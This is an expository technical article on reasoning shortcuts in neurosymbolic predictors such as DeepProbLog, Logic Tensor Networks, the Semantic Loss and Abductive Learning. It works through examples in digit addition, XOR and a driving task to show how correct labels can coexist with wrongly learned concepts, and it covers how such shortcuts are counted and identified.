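# Reasoning shortcuts across neurosymbolic architectures: probabilistic, fuzzy, embedding-space and generative systems

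## Neurosymbolic predictors and what a reasoning shortcut is

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic logic. Neural networks do well at perception, such as learning from enough examples to sort photographs or handwriting into categories. Logic draws conclusions from explicit rules that a person can read and check. Researchers have combined the two in dozens of ways, which De Smet and De Raedt (2025) call an "alphabet soup" of systems in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*. They propose a definition that covers most of these systems. A logical formula selects certain states of the world, a belief function (usually a neural network) gives each state a weight, and the system adds up the weights of the selected states.

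Most work on reasoning shortcuts concerns neurosymbolic predictors, systems that predict a label for an input and whose predictions should obey rules written beforehand. The standard example is adding two handwritten digits, which *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić et al., 2019) used to introduce DeepProbLog. The input is a pair of images from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. The concepts are the named, discrete properties that matter for the task, here the digit in each image. The label is the answer given in the training data, in this case the sum. The prior knowledge, K for short, is a logical formula that ties concepts to labels, such as "the label equals the left digit plus the right digit" in this example. A neural network called the concept extractor turns the images into degrees of belief in each possible digit. An inference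 layer then uses K to derive the label from those beliefs.

Training usually relies only on labels for the final output. An example might pair images of a 3 and a 5 with the number 8, with no label for either digit. If the predicted sum is wrong, the training procedure traces the error back through the inference layer and adjusts the network. Developers train this way because labelling every concept in every image is expensive, and because K looks as if it should make up for the missing labels. Manhaeve and colleagues wrote the addition rule in one line of code, so the system only had to learn the digit classifier. They expected the classifier to work in any other task involving digits, and the system to add multi-digit numbers without further training.

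That expectation rests on the concepts meaning what their names suggest. In an ordinary program, a variable called "left digit" holds the left digit because the programmer put it there. In a neurosymbolic predictor, the name belongs to an output of a neural network, which gets its meaning only through training. Attaching a symbol to the thing in the world it is meant to name is a general difficulty that philosophers and AI researchers call symbol grounding. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), shows how easily it goes wrong even in addition. A designer sets aside ten outputs for the left digit and ten for the right. The trained network may use the first ten for the right digit and the other ten for the left, and every sum will still be correct because addition works in either order.

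### Right answers from wrong concepts

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) give an example of a harmful mix-up between concepts. A self-driving car must decide from a camera image whether to stop or go. Its concepts include "red light" and "pedestrian", and its prior knowledge says that it must stop if either is present. Suppose the concept extractor reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian. The car's driving decisions are still all correct: it stops for a pedestrian where there is no traffic light, stops at a red light when nobody is crossing, and goes on an empty road with a green light.

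Training on the decisions cannot separate the two concepts. Suppose the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2, and the system treats the two as independent. The probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the system assigns "stop" a probability of 0.92. Swapping the two inputs gives the same result because "or" is symmetric, so the label doesn't indicate which concept was true.

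A reasoning shortcut occurs when a predictor gives the right labels and fully complies with K but attaches the wrong meanings to its concepts. Such cases can be described without reference to pixels by using a concept remapping, a function that maps each combination of true concepts to the concepts the system predicts. The intended remapping is the identity, which maps pedestrians to pedestrians and red lights to red lights. Any other remapping that still produces the right label on all the training data is a reasoning shortcut. This definition is mathematically exact and lets researchers count the shortcuts in a given task.

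Digit addition can also have shortcuts when there are few training examples. The survey by Marconato and colleagues considers a training set of only two examples: a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 2 and a 3 with the sum 5. A network that reads each digit correctly fits both. So does a network that reads the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 2 as a 4 and the 3 as a 1, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 4 + 1 = 5. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces cases of this kind to symmetries among the constraints. In its small addition problem, whose four concepts are digits, swapping 1 and 2 leaves every constraint satisfied.

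More data can help with the digits. One extra example, two images of a 2 with the sum 4, rules out reading a 2 as a 4. But in the driving task, a car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights would still predict every label correctly, even if the training set contained every possible combination of lights and pedestrians, all correctly labeled. This separates a reasoning shortcut from an ordinary learning error, which produces a wrong label on some input and which more examples tend to correct.

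Wrongly learned concepts cause trouble when someone uses them for anything besides predicting the original label. Marconato and colleagues in 2023 imagined moving the car's concept extractor into an autonomous ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency. When the ambulance approaches a pedestrian, the extractor outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on, even though the new system's rules and its inference from them are correct. The digit reader with the odd mapping fails in the same way if its owner switches from sums to products. For a 2 and a 3, it would return 4 × 1 = 4 instead of 6. Further training can also corrupt new concepts. If developers later add stop signs to the car's rules, the extractor may learn to group them under its already corrupted "red light" concept.

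Reasoning shortcuts can make explanations wrong even when the decision is right. This undermines one of the main reasons to build a neurosymbolic system, which is that users can ask which concepts led to a decision. When a car stops for a pedestrian, for example, its explanation may be that the light was red. Formal verification has a similar weakness. An engineer may try to prove that a vehicle always stops when a pedestrian is on the road, but the proof uses a learned "pedestrian" concept. If that concept picks out something else, the proof doesn't establish that the vehicle stops for pedestrians.

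Neurosymbolic predictors can still be useful despite shortcuts. Shortcuts do no harm when people need only accurate labels that obey the rules, as the survey by Marconato and colleagues acknowledges. They matter when people want to reuse the learned concepts or use them to explain predictions, and they can't be detected from label accuracy.

### The four predictors studied most

Research on shortcuts has concentrated on four designs. They share the parts described above but use K differently.

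Probabilistic predictors treat the network's outputs as probabilities and reason with them exactly. The best-known is DeepProbLog, a programming language that extends probabilistic logic programming with neural networks. It calculates the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all combinations of concepts that fit the label according to K. Manhaeve and colleagues give the example of adding the digits in two images, a 0 followed by a 1. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1; for the second image, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6. Two combinations add up to 1, so the label 1 has probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50. Training increases this total, and probability assigned to the wrong combination (1 and then 0) counts towards it just as probability assigned to the right one does. A label that contradicts K given the predicted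 concepts gets probability zero. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of concepts, so DeepProbLog first compiles the formula into a compact circuit to make the calculation manageable.

The Semantic Loss uses the same kind of probability but moves it into the training objective. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, defined a penalty equal, up to a constant factor, to the negative logarithm of the probability that a random draw from the network's outputs satisfies the formula. The less likely a valid draw is, the larger the penalty. Developers multiply it by a weight and add it to the usual training loss. To build a neurosymbolic predictor, they have the network output both concepts and labels, and the penalty pushes the two into agreement. After training, the network predicts labels directly,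 without K, so prediction takes little compute, but nothing guarantees that a prediction obeys the rules. Logically equivalent formulas always produce the same penalty, an advantage that fuzzy methods often lack.

Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, as in fuzzy logic. In the version described in *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020), "a and b" has the truth degree ab, and "a or b" has the degree a + b − ab. Training adjusts the network to make the formulas in K as true as possible on the data. For an addition with the sum 3, this means raising the truth of at least one of four readings: 0 and 3, 3 and 0, 1 and 2, or 2 and 1. At prediction time the system takes the most probable concepts and picks the label that best satisfies K. For the car's 0.9 and 0.2, fuzzy "or" gives 0.92, the same as the probabilistic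 calculation, but the two methods can differ. For DeepProbLog's example, written as "0 and 1, or 1 and 0", these operators give about 0.49, while probability theory gives 0.50.

Abductive Learning works backwards from the label. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning*, modelled it on how Charles Bowditch deciphered Mayan numerals. He guessed what a glyph stood for, checked the guess against the arithmetic of the calendar, and revised it if the two disagreed. In Abductive Learning, the network guesses the concepts and the reasoner checks whether they yield the known label. If they do not, the reasoner searches for concepts that do, preferring those closest to the network's guess, and the network trains on them as if they were the correct annotations. Because the reasoner only supplies corrected targets, it can be an ordinary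 logic program, without the smooth functions that the other three designs require. Suppose the label is the sum of two digits, 9, and the network has read 3 and 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9, and two of them, (4, 5) and (3, 6), change just one digit of the guess. At most one of the two is right. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) notes that the incorrect candidates can mislead the network's training.

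If the concept extractor puts all its belief in a single combination, say a 2 and a 3, all four designs return the label that ordinary logic would return, 5. (For the Semantic Loss, this assumes that training has reduced the penalty to zero, since the label comes from the network itself.) The designs differ when the belief is spread over several combinations.

### What "equally exposed" can mean

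In their survey, Marconato and colleagues argue that shortcuts stem from ambiguity in the knowledge and should therefore arise "regardless of how the reasoning step is implemented". They extend this expectation beyond the four predictors to systems that mix probabilistic and fuzzy logic, to theorem provers that store symbols as vectors and, more tentatively, to generative models, though they write that the theory still needs work before it covers these cases. Whether the expectation is right depends on how it is read, because "all architectures are equally exposed" can mean three different things.

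It can mean that the same deterministic shortcuts exist for every architecture. A deterministic shortcut maps each combination of true concepts to a single combination of predicted concepts. An example is the car that reports a red light, with full confidence, every time there is a pedestrian. Such a shortcut never spreads belief over several combinations, so the differences between inference layers have no effect on it.

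The architectures do not necessarily share their non-deterministic shortcuts, which divide belief among several combinations. The survey by Marconato and colleagues acknowledges that such a remapping may be a shortcut for one inference layer and not for another. For example, a car might see a lone pedestrian and assign a degree of 0.5 to both "red light" and "pedestrian". Under the product rule that Logic Tensor Networks commonly use, "red light or pedestrian" then has the degree 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the formula is not fully satisfied and training can still improve on this answer. Łukasiewicz logic, another fuzzy system, adds the two degrees and caps the result at 1, which makes "stop" completely true and the same answer a perfect shortcut. De Smet and De Raedt give a similar example, in which half a coffee and half a publication suffice for happiness.

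The strongest claim is that training ends in shortcuts equally often whatever the architecture. Two systems with the same possible shortcuts could still learn them at different rates, because training moves in small steps from random weights and the inference layer shapes those steps. According to the survey, for example, Logic Tensor Networks and Abductive Learning get stuck in poor local solutions more readily than the probabilistic methods do. Even a complete list of possible shortcuts therefore can't show how often training reaches them. Measuring that requires repeated training runs and a set of true concept labels to check the results against.

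## The argument that shortcuts come from the knowledge

The claim that all architectures have the same deterministic shortcuts does not depend on experiments. It follows from a few assumptions about the structure and training of a neurosymbolic predictor. In the theory that the survey by Marconato and colleagues sets out, these come down to four premises:

1. The prior knowledge K gives the right label on all training data under at least one concept remapping other than the identity.
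2. Every inference layer returns the label that K dictates whenever the concept extractor commits to a single combination of concepts.
3. The concept extractor is flexible enough to learn that remapping.
4. Training rewards correct labels and nothing else.

Suppose all four are true and a network has learned the remapping. For each image it reports one definite combination of concepts, sometimes the wrong one. Any inference layer then applies K to that combination and gets the right label. The training loss is as low as it would be with the right concepts, so training has no error left to correct. This argument doesn't depend on whether the system uses probabilities or fuzzy degrees of truth, so a deterministic shortcut for DeepProbLog is also one for Logic Tensor Networks, and vice versa.

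The argument also requires that each input show its concepts unambiguously, that the true concepts determine the label, and that K be correct. Marconato and colleagues count both digit addition and the simplified driving task as meeting these conditions. A foggy image in which nobody could tell whether someone is crossing the road would violate the first condition.

### Why labels cannot pin down the concepts

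Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues ask whether labels identify the concept extractor in this sense. Let f be the concept extractor, which turns an input into a distribution over combinations of concepts, and β the inference layer, which turns that distribution into one over labels. Stars mark the true versions, f\* and β\*, which generated the data. A predictor fits the data as well as possible exactly when β(f(x)) = β\*(f\*(x)) for almost every input x. This condition constrains f only in combination with β.

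Suppose β\* gives the same label to two different combinations of concepts, p and p′. A new extractor could output p′ for the inputs whose true concepts are p and otherwise match f\*. Combined with β\*, it gives the same labels as the true predictor on every input. The two predictors therefore fit equally well, however many examples of the same kind are added, so f\* is not identifiable from those examples.

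Whether two combinations share a label depends on K. For example, with two binary concepts, C₁ and C₂, and the label 2C₁ + C₂, the four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each label comes from only one combination, so a system that gets all four labels right must also get the concepts right. If the label is instead "C₁ or C₂", three of the four combinations give the same label, and a system can confuse those three and still get every label right. The rule that the car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian has this form.

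### Counting the shortcuts

Non-identifiability shows that shortcuts exist but not how many. For deterministic shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues derived an exact count in 2023. With a small adjustment from the later survey, it reads:

number of deterministic shortcuts = Σ_α 1{β\*(α(g)) = β\*(g) for every g in the training data} − 1

Here α runs over the concept remappings that the extractor can learn, and g is a combination of true concepts. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the remappings that keep every training label correct, and subtracting 1 removes the identity. The 2023 formula leaves the identity in, so its totals are one higher. The formula contains the true rule β\* but no term for the inference layer, so the count is the same whichever inference layer is used.

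The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits has few enough remappings to count by hand. The concepts are the two bits, and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. A remapping sends each of the four possible pairs of bits to one of the same four pairs, so there are 4⁴ = 256 remappings. To keep the labels right, a remapping must send equal pairs to equal pairs and unequal pairs to unequal pairs.

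| True bits | Label | Readings that keep the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |

Two choices in each of four rows give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 label-preserving remappings. One is the identity, so there are 15 shortcuts. Some do less damage than others. Three keep all four combinations distinct, including one that swaps (0, 1) with (1, 0) and leaves the equal pairs alone. The other 12 merge different combinations. One of these maps both equal pairs to (0, 0) and both unequal pairs to (0, 1). Its "left bit" is always 0 and its "right bit" is the label, so the network has computed the answer itself and the reasoning step adds nothing.

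The same method works for any task whose training data contain every combination and whose extractor can learn any remapping. If n combinations share a label, each can be mapped to any of the n, which gives nⁿ possibilities. Multiplying these figures across the labels gives the total number of remappings. For "red light or pedestrian", three combinations mean stop and one means go, so there are 3³ × 1¹ = 27 remappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. The XOR of three bits has 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 remappings. Adding two digits has about 5 × 10⁷⁸, because ten pairs of digits sum to 9, nine pairs sum to 8, and so on. For BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam frames with 21 binary concepts, Marconato and colleagues put the number for the "forward" and "stop" decisions alone at 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰.

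Gaps in the data raise the count further. If the XOR training set has no example of (1, 1), a remapping can send that combination to any of the four combinations, so the number of label-preserving remappings rises from 16 to 32.

### Whether inference layers agree on definite concepts

The result applies across architectures on the premise that all inference layers treat definite concepts alike. In 2023 Marconato and colleagues checked this premise for fuzzy logic and for the Semantic Loss, starting from a deterministic shortcut for DeepProbLog. Fuzzy logic usually builds its operators from a t-norm, a function that extends logical "and" to degrees of truth between 0 and 1. These operators behave like ordinary logic when every degree is exactly 0 or 1. Given the concepts that the shortcut predicts, the right label therefore satisfies K completely and every other label satisfies it less, so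 the shortcut also has minimal loss in Logic Tensor Networks. A fuzzy system with other operators would need a separate check.

In Abductive Learning, the training procedure makes shortcuts stable. If the network's guess is wrong but still yields the known label, the closest combination the reasoner can find is the guess itself, so the network trains on that wrong guess.

The Semantic Loss fits the premise only loosely, because its network predicts the labels itself and has no separate reasoning stage. Marconato and colleagues concede in a footnote to their survey that their equation for predictors does not cover it, but they keep it in the theory because deterministic shortcuts behave "essentially the same" under it. Its penalty is zero whenever the predicted concepts and the true label together satisfy K, which a deterministic shortcut achieves on every training example. If the network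 also predicts the labels correctly, both parts of the loss are at their minimum. A network trained with the Semantic Loss can therefore learn the shortcut too, but the effects may differ on new inputs, where the predicted labels need not follow K.

The premise also requires that K be fixed in advance. A system that learns its rules can combine wrong concepts with wrong rules, and these joint reasoning shortcuts can far outnumber ordinary ones. The premise does not cover non-deterministic shortcuts either. However, if the inference layer meets a condition called extremality, as the probabilistic predictors do, a count of zero deterministic shortcuts rules out non-deterministic ones too.

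### What the concept extractor can express

All the counts so far are for an extractor that can learn any remapping. Real networks are less flexible, and designers can restrict them further. The most effective restriction is to process each object separately, which Marconato and colleagues call disentanglement.

For XOR, this means that the network processes each bit separately and can do only four things to it: keep it, flip it, always output 0 or always output 1. A constant output makes the two readings equal, so the system predicts 0 for every input and gets half the cases wrong. Keeping the bits is the intended solution. Flipping both leaves their XOR unchanged, and this is the only one of the 15 shortcuts that survives. Giving each bit its own network adds no others, because flipping just one bit inverts every label. With three bits and a shared network, flipping every bit changes the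 label, so none of the 65,535 shortcuts survives.

Separate processing also removes all the shortcuts in digit addition if every digit appears in the training data paired with itself, because two images of the same digit c must add up to 2c, which fixes the value of c. In the 2023 experiments on three-bit XOR and digit addition, with every combination in the training set, none of the systems tested (DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks) learned a shortcut with separate processing.

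Separate processing helps less when the training data cover only some combinations. Marconato and colleagues also built MNIST-EvenOdd, a version of digit addition that uses only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. The even digits appear in the sums 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, and the odd digits in 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9, each in both orders. Once the network assigns a value to the 8, the sums determine the values of all the other even digits. Six values for the 8, from 3 to 8, keep every even digit between 0 and 9. The odd digits also allow six solutions, which gives 36 label-preserving remappings, 35 of which are shortcuts. The 2023 paper gives seven solutions for each group, but its equations allow only six. The solver that Takemura, Inoue and Nishino used in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* also found 35 shortcuts.

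One of the 35 reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, and 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 as 6, 8, 0, 2 and 4. It reads every even digit as odd and every odd digit as even. It never reads two different digits as the same one, and all the training sums stay correct.

The architecture therefore affects shortcuts through the extractor. Systems with the same extractor have the same deterministic shortcuts even if their inference layers differ, but changing the extractor may change those shortcuts. How far designers can use this depends on the input. Digits in separate images are already separated, but in a dashcam frame, the pedestrians and traffic lights must first be located, either by people drawing boxes by hand or by an object detector that makes its own errors.

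### When correct labels guarantee correct concepts

The argument assumes that training rewards only correct labels, which is standard practice but which developers can change. They can label some concepts directly, or penalize failure to reconstruct the input, which discourages remappings that merge concepts. They can also train on a second task that uses the same concepts, so that a remapping must get both sets of labels right. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the training pairs are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The sums alone allow one shortcut, which reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. Training on the products as well excludes it, because 1 × 3 is 3 and the shortcut gives 0 × 4 = 0.

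If developers do train on labels alone, they need to know when a low error rate on labels implies a low error rate on concepts. Several groups have studied this with statistical learning theory, which bounds the error of a trained system. The survey by Marconato and colleagues brings their results together.

Yang and colleagues (2024) defined knowledge complexity as the number of concept combinations that K rules out for a label, averaged over the labels in the data. With N possible combinations, the maximum is N − 1, which a task reaches when every label leaves exactly one combination. In the driving example N is 4. "Go" rules out three combinations and "stop" rules out one, so with equal numbers of both labels the complexity is 2, below the maximum of 3. Yang and colleagues proved that whenever the complexity is below the maximum, some extractor makes no label errors while its concept risk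 grows without limit. They measure risk by a logarithmic loss, which tends to infinity as the probability of the true concepts goes to zero. The theorem restates non-identifiability in terms of risk and, like the earlier result, assumes an unrestricted extractor.

Wang and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption. They studied inputs that consist of k similar objects, such as k digits, with one network reading each object separately. Their condition on K, called k-unambiguity, is easy to check. It holds if filling all k places with the same concept value gives a different label for each value. Addition of two digits satisfies it, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on are all different. The XOR of two bits does not, because 0 and 0 give the same label as 1 and 1. The XOR of three bits does, which agrees with the count of zero shortcuts for a shared network.

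When K passes this test, the concept error is at most on the order of the label error raised to the power 1/k. For two digits, this is the square root of the label error, so lowering the bound on the concept error by a factor of ten requires lowering the label error by a factor of a hundred. The number of training examples that the theorem requires for a concept error of ε grows roughly as 1/εᵏ, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of objects grows. When K fails the test, the network can misread every object and still have zero label error.

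This guarantee requires training examples in which a value repeats. MNIST-EvenOdd uses the same addition rule and the same kind of shared network, but none of its training pairs contains the same digit twice, and it still has 35 shortcuts.

He and Li (2025) gave a condition that takes the training examples into account. They turned a learning task into a constraint satisfaction problem, which is a set of unknowns and the conditions they must meet. They proved that the task is learnable if and only if this problem has exactly one solution. If it has several, the concept error that remains with unlimited data depends on how much the solutions differ. The procedure resembles the shortcut count, except that He and Li left out remappings that go wrong only on combinations missing from the training data.

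### Checking a task before training

Because shortcuts depend on the knowledge K and the data, one can look for them before training a model. Takemura and colleagues treat the search as a constraint satisfaction problem and ask whether a set of explicit constraints leaves only the intended mapping.

They proved that a task without shortcuts must have what they call the discrimination property, meaning that exchanging two concept values in a valid mapping always breaks some constraint. If an exchange breaks no constraint, the result is itself a shortcut. However, a task can have the property and still have shortcuts. In their counterexample, a network has three outputs, each with a value of 0, 1 or 2. The second value must be one more than the first, and the third one more than the second, with 0 following 2. The intended values are 0, 1, 2. Exchanging any two breaks a constraint, but moving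 all three one step along gives 1, 2, 0, and another step gives 2, 0, 1. Both results satisfy every constraint, so they are shortcuts that a test of pairwise exchanges would miss.

The theory of Takemura and colleagues covers only one-to-one mappings, so it excludes shortcuts that merge concepts. MNIST-Half, an addition task with the digits 0 to 4, has no one-to-one shortcut, but it has two that merge digits. One of them maps both 2 and 4 to 3, and maps 3 to 2. The training sums 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6 then become 3 + 2 and 3 + 3, which have the same totals.

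Checking a task completely for shortcuts can take a lot of computation. Takemura and colleagues proved that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard in general as showing that a logical formula has no solution. Counting the shortcuts is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Benchmark tasks are still small enough for a solver. On eight of them, each analysis took about half a second or less, although the solver stopped at 10,000 mappings, a limit that four of the tasks reached when mappings could merge concepts.

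The same experiments suggest how many constraints must be added to remove shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues used a procedure that finds a shortcut, fixes the meaning of one concept that the shortcut gets wrong, and repeats. MNIST-Half needed one such fix. BDD-OIA needed 21, one for each of its concepts. The BDD-OIA count may overstate the difficulty, because the experiment used a handful of artificial examples in place of the driving data. A full training set would add constraints and might leave fewer shortcuts.

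### From four predictors to all architectures

In 2023 Marconato and colleagues conjectured that shortcuts carry over to all neurosymbolic approaches that do not specifically address the causes they had identified. In their 2026 survey, their confidence varies with the architecture. They write that shortcuts "plausibly affect" extensions of the four predictors, as well as the probabilistic-fuzzy system NeuPSL and neural theorem provers. They note that researchers have already identified shortcuts in SATNet, which uses vectors for both perception and reasoning. For generative models they only "postulate" that shortcuts might occur, except where reconstruction prevents them.

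These hedges are appropriate because the argument applies to a new architecture only if its premises hold there, and several of the candidates put a premise in doubt. A theorem prover that compares symbols by similarity may depart from K even when the concepts are definite. SATNet learns its rules, so it has no fixed K for an inference layer to agree with, and a generative model trains on more than labels.

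The survey also extends its conclusion from propositional to first-order logic. Propositional logic works with a fixed list of statements, such as "the light is red". First-order logic adds objects and general claims about them, such as "every car ahead has stopped". DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks can handle first-order rules, but the formal results cover only propositional ones. A footnote in the survey argues that since first-order logic includes propositional logic, "we can safely assume" that shortcuts exist there too. They do exist there, because a propositional task with a shortcut is also a first-order task with the same shortcut, but this doesn't show that most first-order tasks have shortcuts. The counting formula also can't be used unchanged when the number of objects varies between inputs, because it sums over remappings of a fixed, finite set of combinations.

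Even where all four premises hold, the argument does not show how often training ends in a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues reason that correct and shortcut predictors have equal label accuracy, so training does not favour the correct one. The loss is indeed the same for both, but training may still reach some solutions more often than others with the same loss. The 15 shortcuts for XOR therefore do not mean that training fails 15 times out of 16. The survey reports that trained systems are often prone to shortcuts that merge concepts, but 12 of the 15 XOR shortcuts are of that kind, so a random choice among the 15 would usually merge concepts too.

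The inference method could affect how likely a network is to learn a shortcut without changing which shortcuts exist. According to the survey, Yang and colleagues showed that Abductive Learning carries a lower risk than other approaches if its distance measure is always zero. All combinations that yield the right label then count as equally close to the network's guess, so a network that has started to learn a shortcut does not automatically get its own mistakes back as training targets.

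## Probabilistic logic: mixtures of shortcuts

The shortcut count leaves out remappings that spread probability over several combinations of concepts. In probabilistic logic, every such shortcut is a weighted average of deterministic solutions.

Written as a formula, a probabilistic predictor's sum for a label y and an input x is

p(y | x; K) = (1/Z) Σ_c 1{c and y together satisfy K} · p(c | x)

Here c runs over all combinations of concepts, called concept vectors, and p(c | x) is the probability that the extractor assigns to c. The expression in braces keeps only the vectors that fit the label. Z rescales the label probabilities so that they add up to 1. If K gives every vector exactly one label, as in addition, Z is 1. The Semantic Loss uses the same sum without Z.

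Only the total belief on vectors that fit the label matters, so moving belief from one such vector to another changes nothing.

### Why mixtures keep the label right

The training sums of MNIST-Half determine the readings of 0 and 1 but allow three readings of 2, 3 and 4. Besides the correct reading, the shortcut already described reads them as 3, 2 and 3, and a second shortcut reads them as 4, 1 and 2.

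Suppose a network gives each reading a weight of one third. For a 2 followed by a 3, it assigns probability 1/3 to each of (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). Each pair adds up to 5, so the label 5 has probability 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1. Any other weights that add up to 1 would give the same result.

The same reasoning works for any task. A mixture combines label-preserving remappings a₁, …, aₘ with weights λ₁, …, λₘ that add up to 1. For true concepts g, it assigns probability λᵢ to the vector aᵢ(g). Each of these vectors has the right label, so the label's probability is the sum of the weights, which is 1.

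The converse also holds for an extractor that can learn any remapping. If the right label has probability 1, the network can't assign any probability to a concept vector with a different label, so its belief must be a mixture of label-preserving remappings. Marconato and colleagues conclude that every non-deterministic shortcut of a probabilistic predictor is a mixture of deterministic solutions. A single deterministic shortcut yields infinitely many others, because it can be mixed with the intended solution in any proportion.

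### Extremality and its theorem

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, introduced a condition called extremality for comparing inference layers on uncertain beliefs. Take two concept vectors c and c′ whose most probable labels differ, and mix them with a weight λ strictly between 0 and 1. In the survey's version, an inference layer β is extremal if it always satisfies

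max_y β(λc + (1 − λ)c′)_y < max( max_y β(c)_y , max_y β(c′)_y )

The left side is the highest probability the mixture gives any label, and the right side is the highest probability either vector alone gives any label. Under this condition, a predictor can't gain by dividing its belief between vectors with different labels.

Probabilistic logic satisfies the condition because its formula only adds up beliefs. In digit addition, the vector (0, 1) gives the sum 1 and the vector (0, 2) gives the sum 2, each with certainty. A mixture of the two gives the sum 1 a probability of λ and the sum 2 a probability of 1 − λ. Both are below 1, so the mixture fits each label worse than the vector that gives that sum.

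Bortolotti and colleagues originally required only that the left side be no larger than the right. The strict inequality matters because when K determines every label with certainty, the right side is 1, which no probability can exceed, so every inference layer passes the weaker test.

The theorem and the shortcut count make the same assumptions about the task. If the task has no deterministic shortcuts and the inference layer is extremal, every predictor that fits the labels perfectly has learned the true concepts. For probabilistic logic, this follows from the result on mixtures, because without deterministic shortcuts the intended remapping is the only one available to mix.

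Because of the theorem, a designer who removes every deterministic shortcut doesn't have to search for uncertain ones separately, but this depends on the method of removal. Smoothing, one proposed remedy, prevents the network from ever becoming fully confident, so it can't learn a deterministic shortcut. Smoothing leaves the ambiguity in K that made those shortcuts possible, however. As Marconato and colleagues point out, a smoothed network can still put 0.5 on each of two vectors with the same label and predict that label with certainty.

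### When a mixture is the better answer

A mixture is still a shortcut, but it can be more useful than a definite one. In the MNIST-Half example, the evenly mixed network has high confidence in the 0 and the 1 and low confidence in the 2, 3 and 4, which are exactly the digits whose meaning the training labels do not determine. Marconato and colleagues call a predictor shortcut-aware if it has high confidence in concepts that no shortcut affects and low confidence in the others. A user could then distrust the low-confidence concepts or collect labels for only those.

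The survey reports that, in practice, neurosymbolic predictors tend to be very confident even in concepts they have learned badly. One reason is an assumption most of them make about how concepts relate to each other.

### The independence assumption

Most probabilistic predictors treat the concepts as independent once the input is known. The extractor gives a separate probability for each concept, and the belief in a whole vector is the product:

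p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x) · … · p(cₖ | x)

The car calculation with 0.9 and 0.2 used this product. Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025), in *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, also use it for an alarm, combining the probability of a burglary from one network with the probability of an earthquake from another.

The independence assumption greatly reduces computation. The 21 binary concepts in BDD-OIA, the dashcam task, have 2²¹ combinations, or about two million. An independent extractor needs only 21 probabilities to assign a belief to each combination, and the compiled circuits that DeepProbLog uses can work with those 21 numbers directly.

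The XOR of two bits shows how the independence assumption can prevent a model from representing a mixture of shortcuts. If the same network classifies both images, the task has one shortcut, which flips every bit. Suppose the images show a 0 and a 1. A shortcut-aware predictor should assign probability one half to each of (0, 1) and (1, 0), so each bit on its own has a probability of one half of being 1. An independent extractor can represent only these per-bit probabilities, and multiplying them gives all four vectors a probability of one quarter.

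| Predicted bits | XOR | Equal mixture of the two solutions | Independent bits, one half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The mixture gives the correct label, 1, with certainty, while the independent extractor gives it a probability of one half. If the extractor's bits have probabilities p and q of being 1, the label 1 has probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This reaches 1 only when one bit is certainly 0 and the other certainly 1, so training pushes the extractor towards just one of the two solutions.

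van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained an independent model on this task 20 times. Every run learned to predict the labels, but 11 of the 20 learned the shortcut. The concept accuracy averaged 45 percent because individual runs were almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong. The models were about equally confident in both cases. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 55 percentage points.

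### How far the problem extends

Some uncertain shortcuts remain possible under independence. Suppose the car sees a pedestrian but no red light. Giving "red light" and "pedestrian" probability 0.5 each makes "stop" only 0.75 probable, the same figure as under the fuzzy product rule. But the car can still predict "stop" with certainty by giving "red light" probability 1 and "pedestrian" 0.5, because a red light means "stop" with or without a pedestrian.

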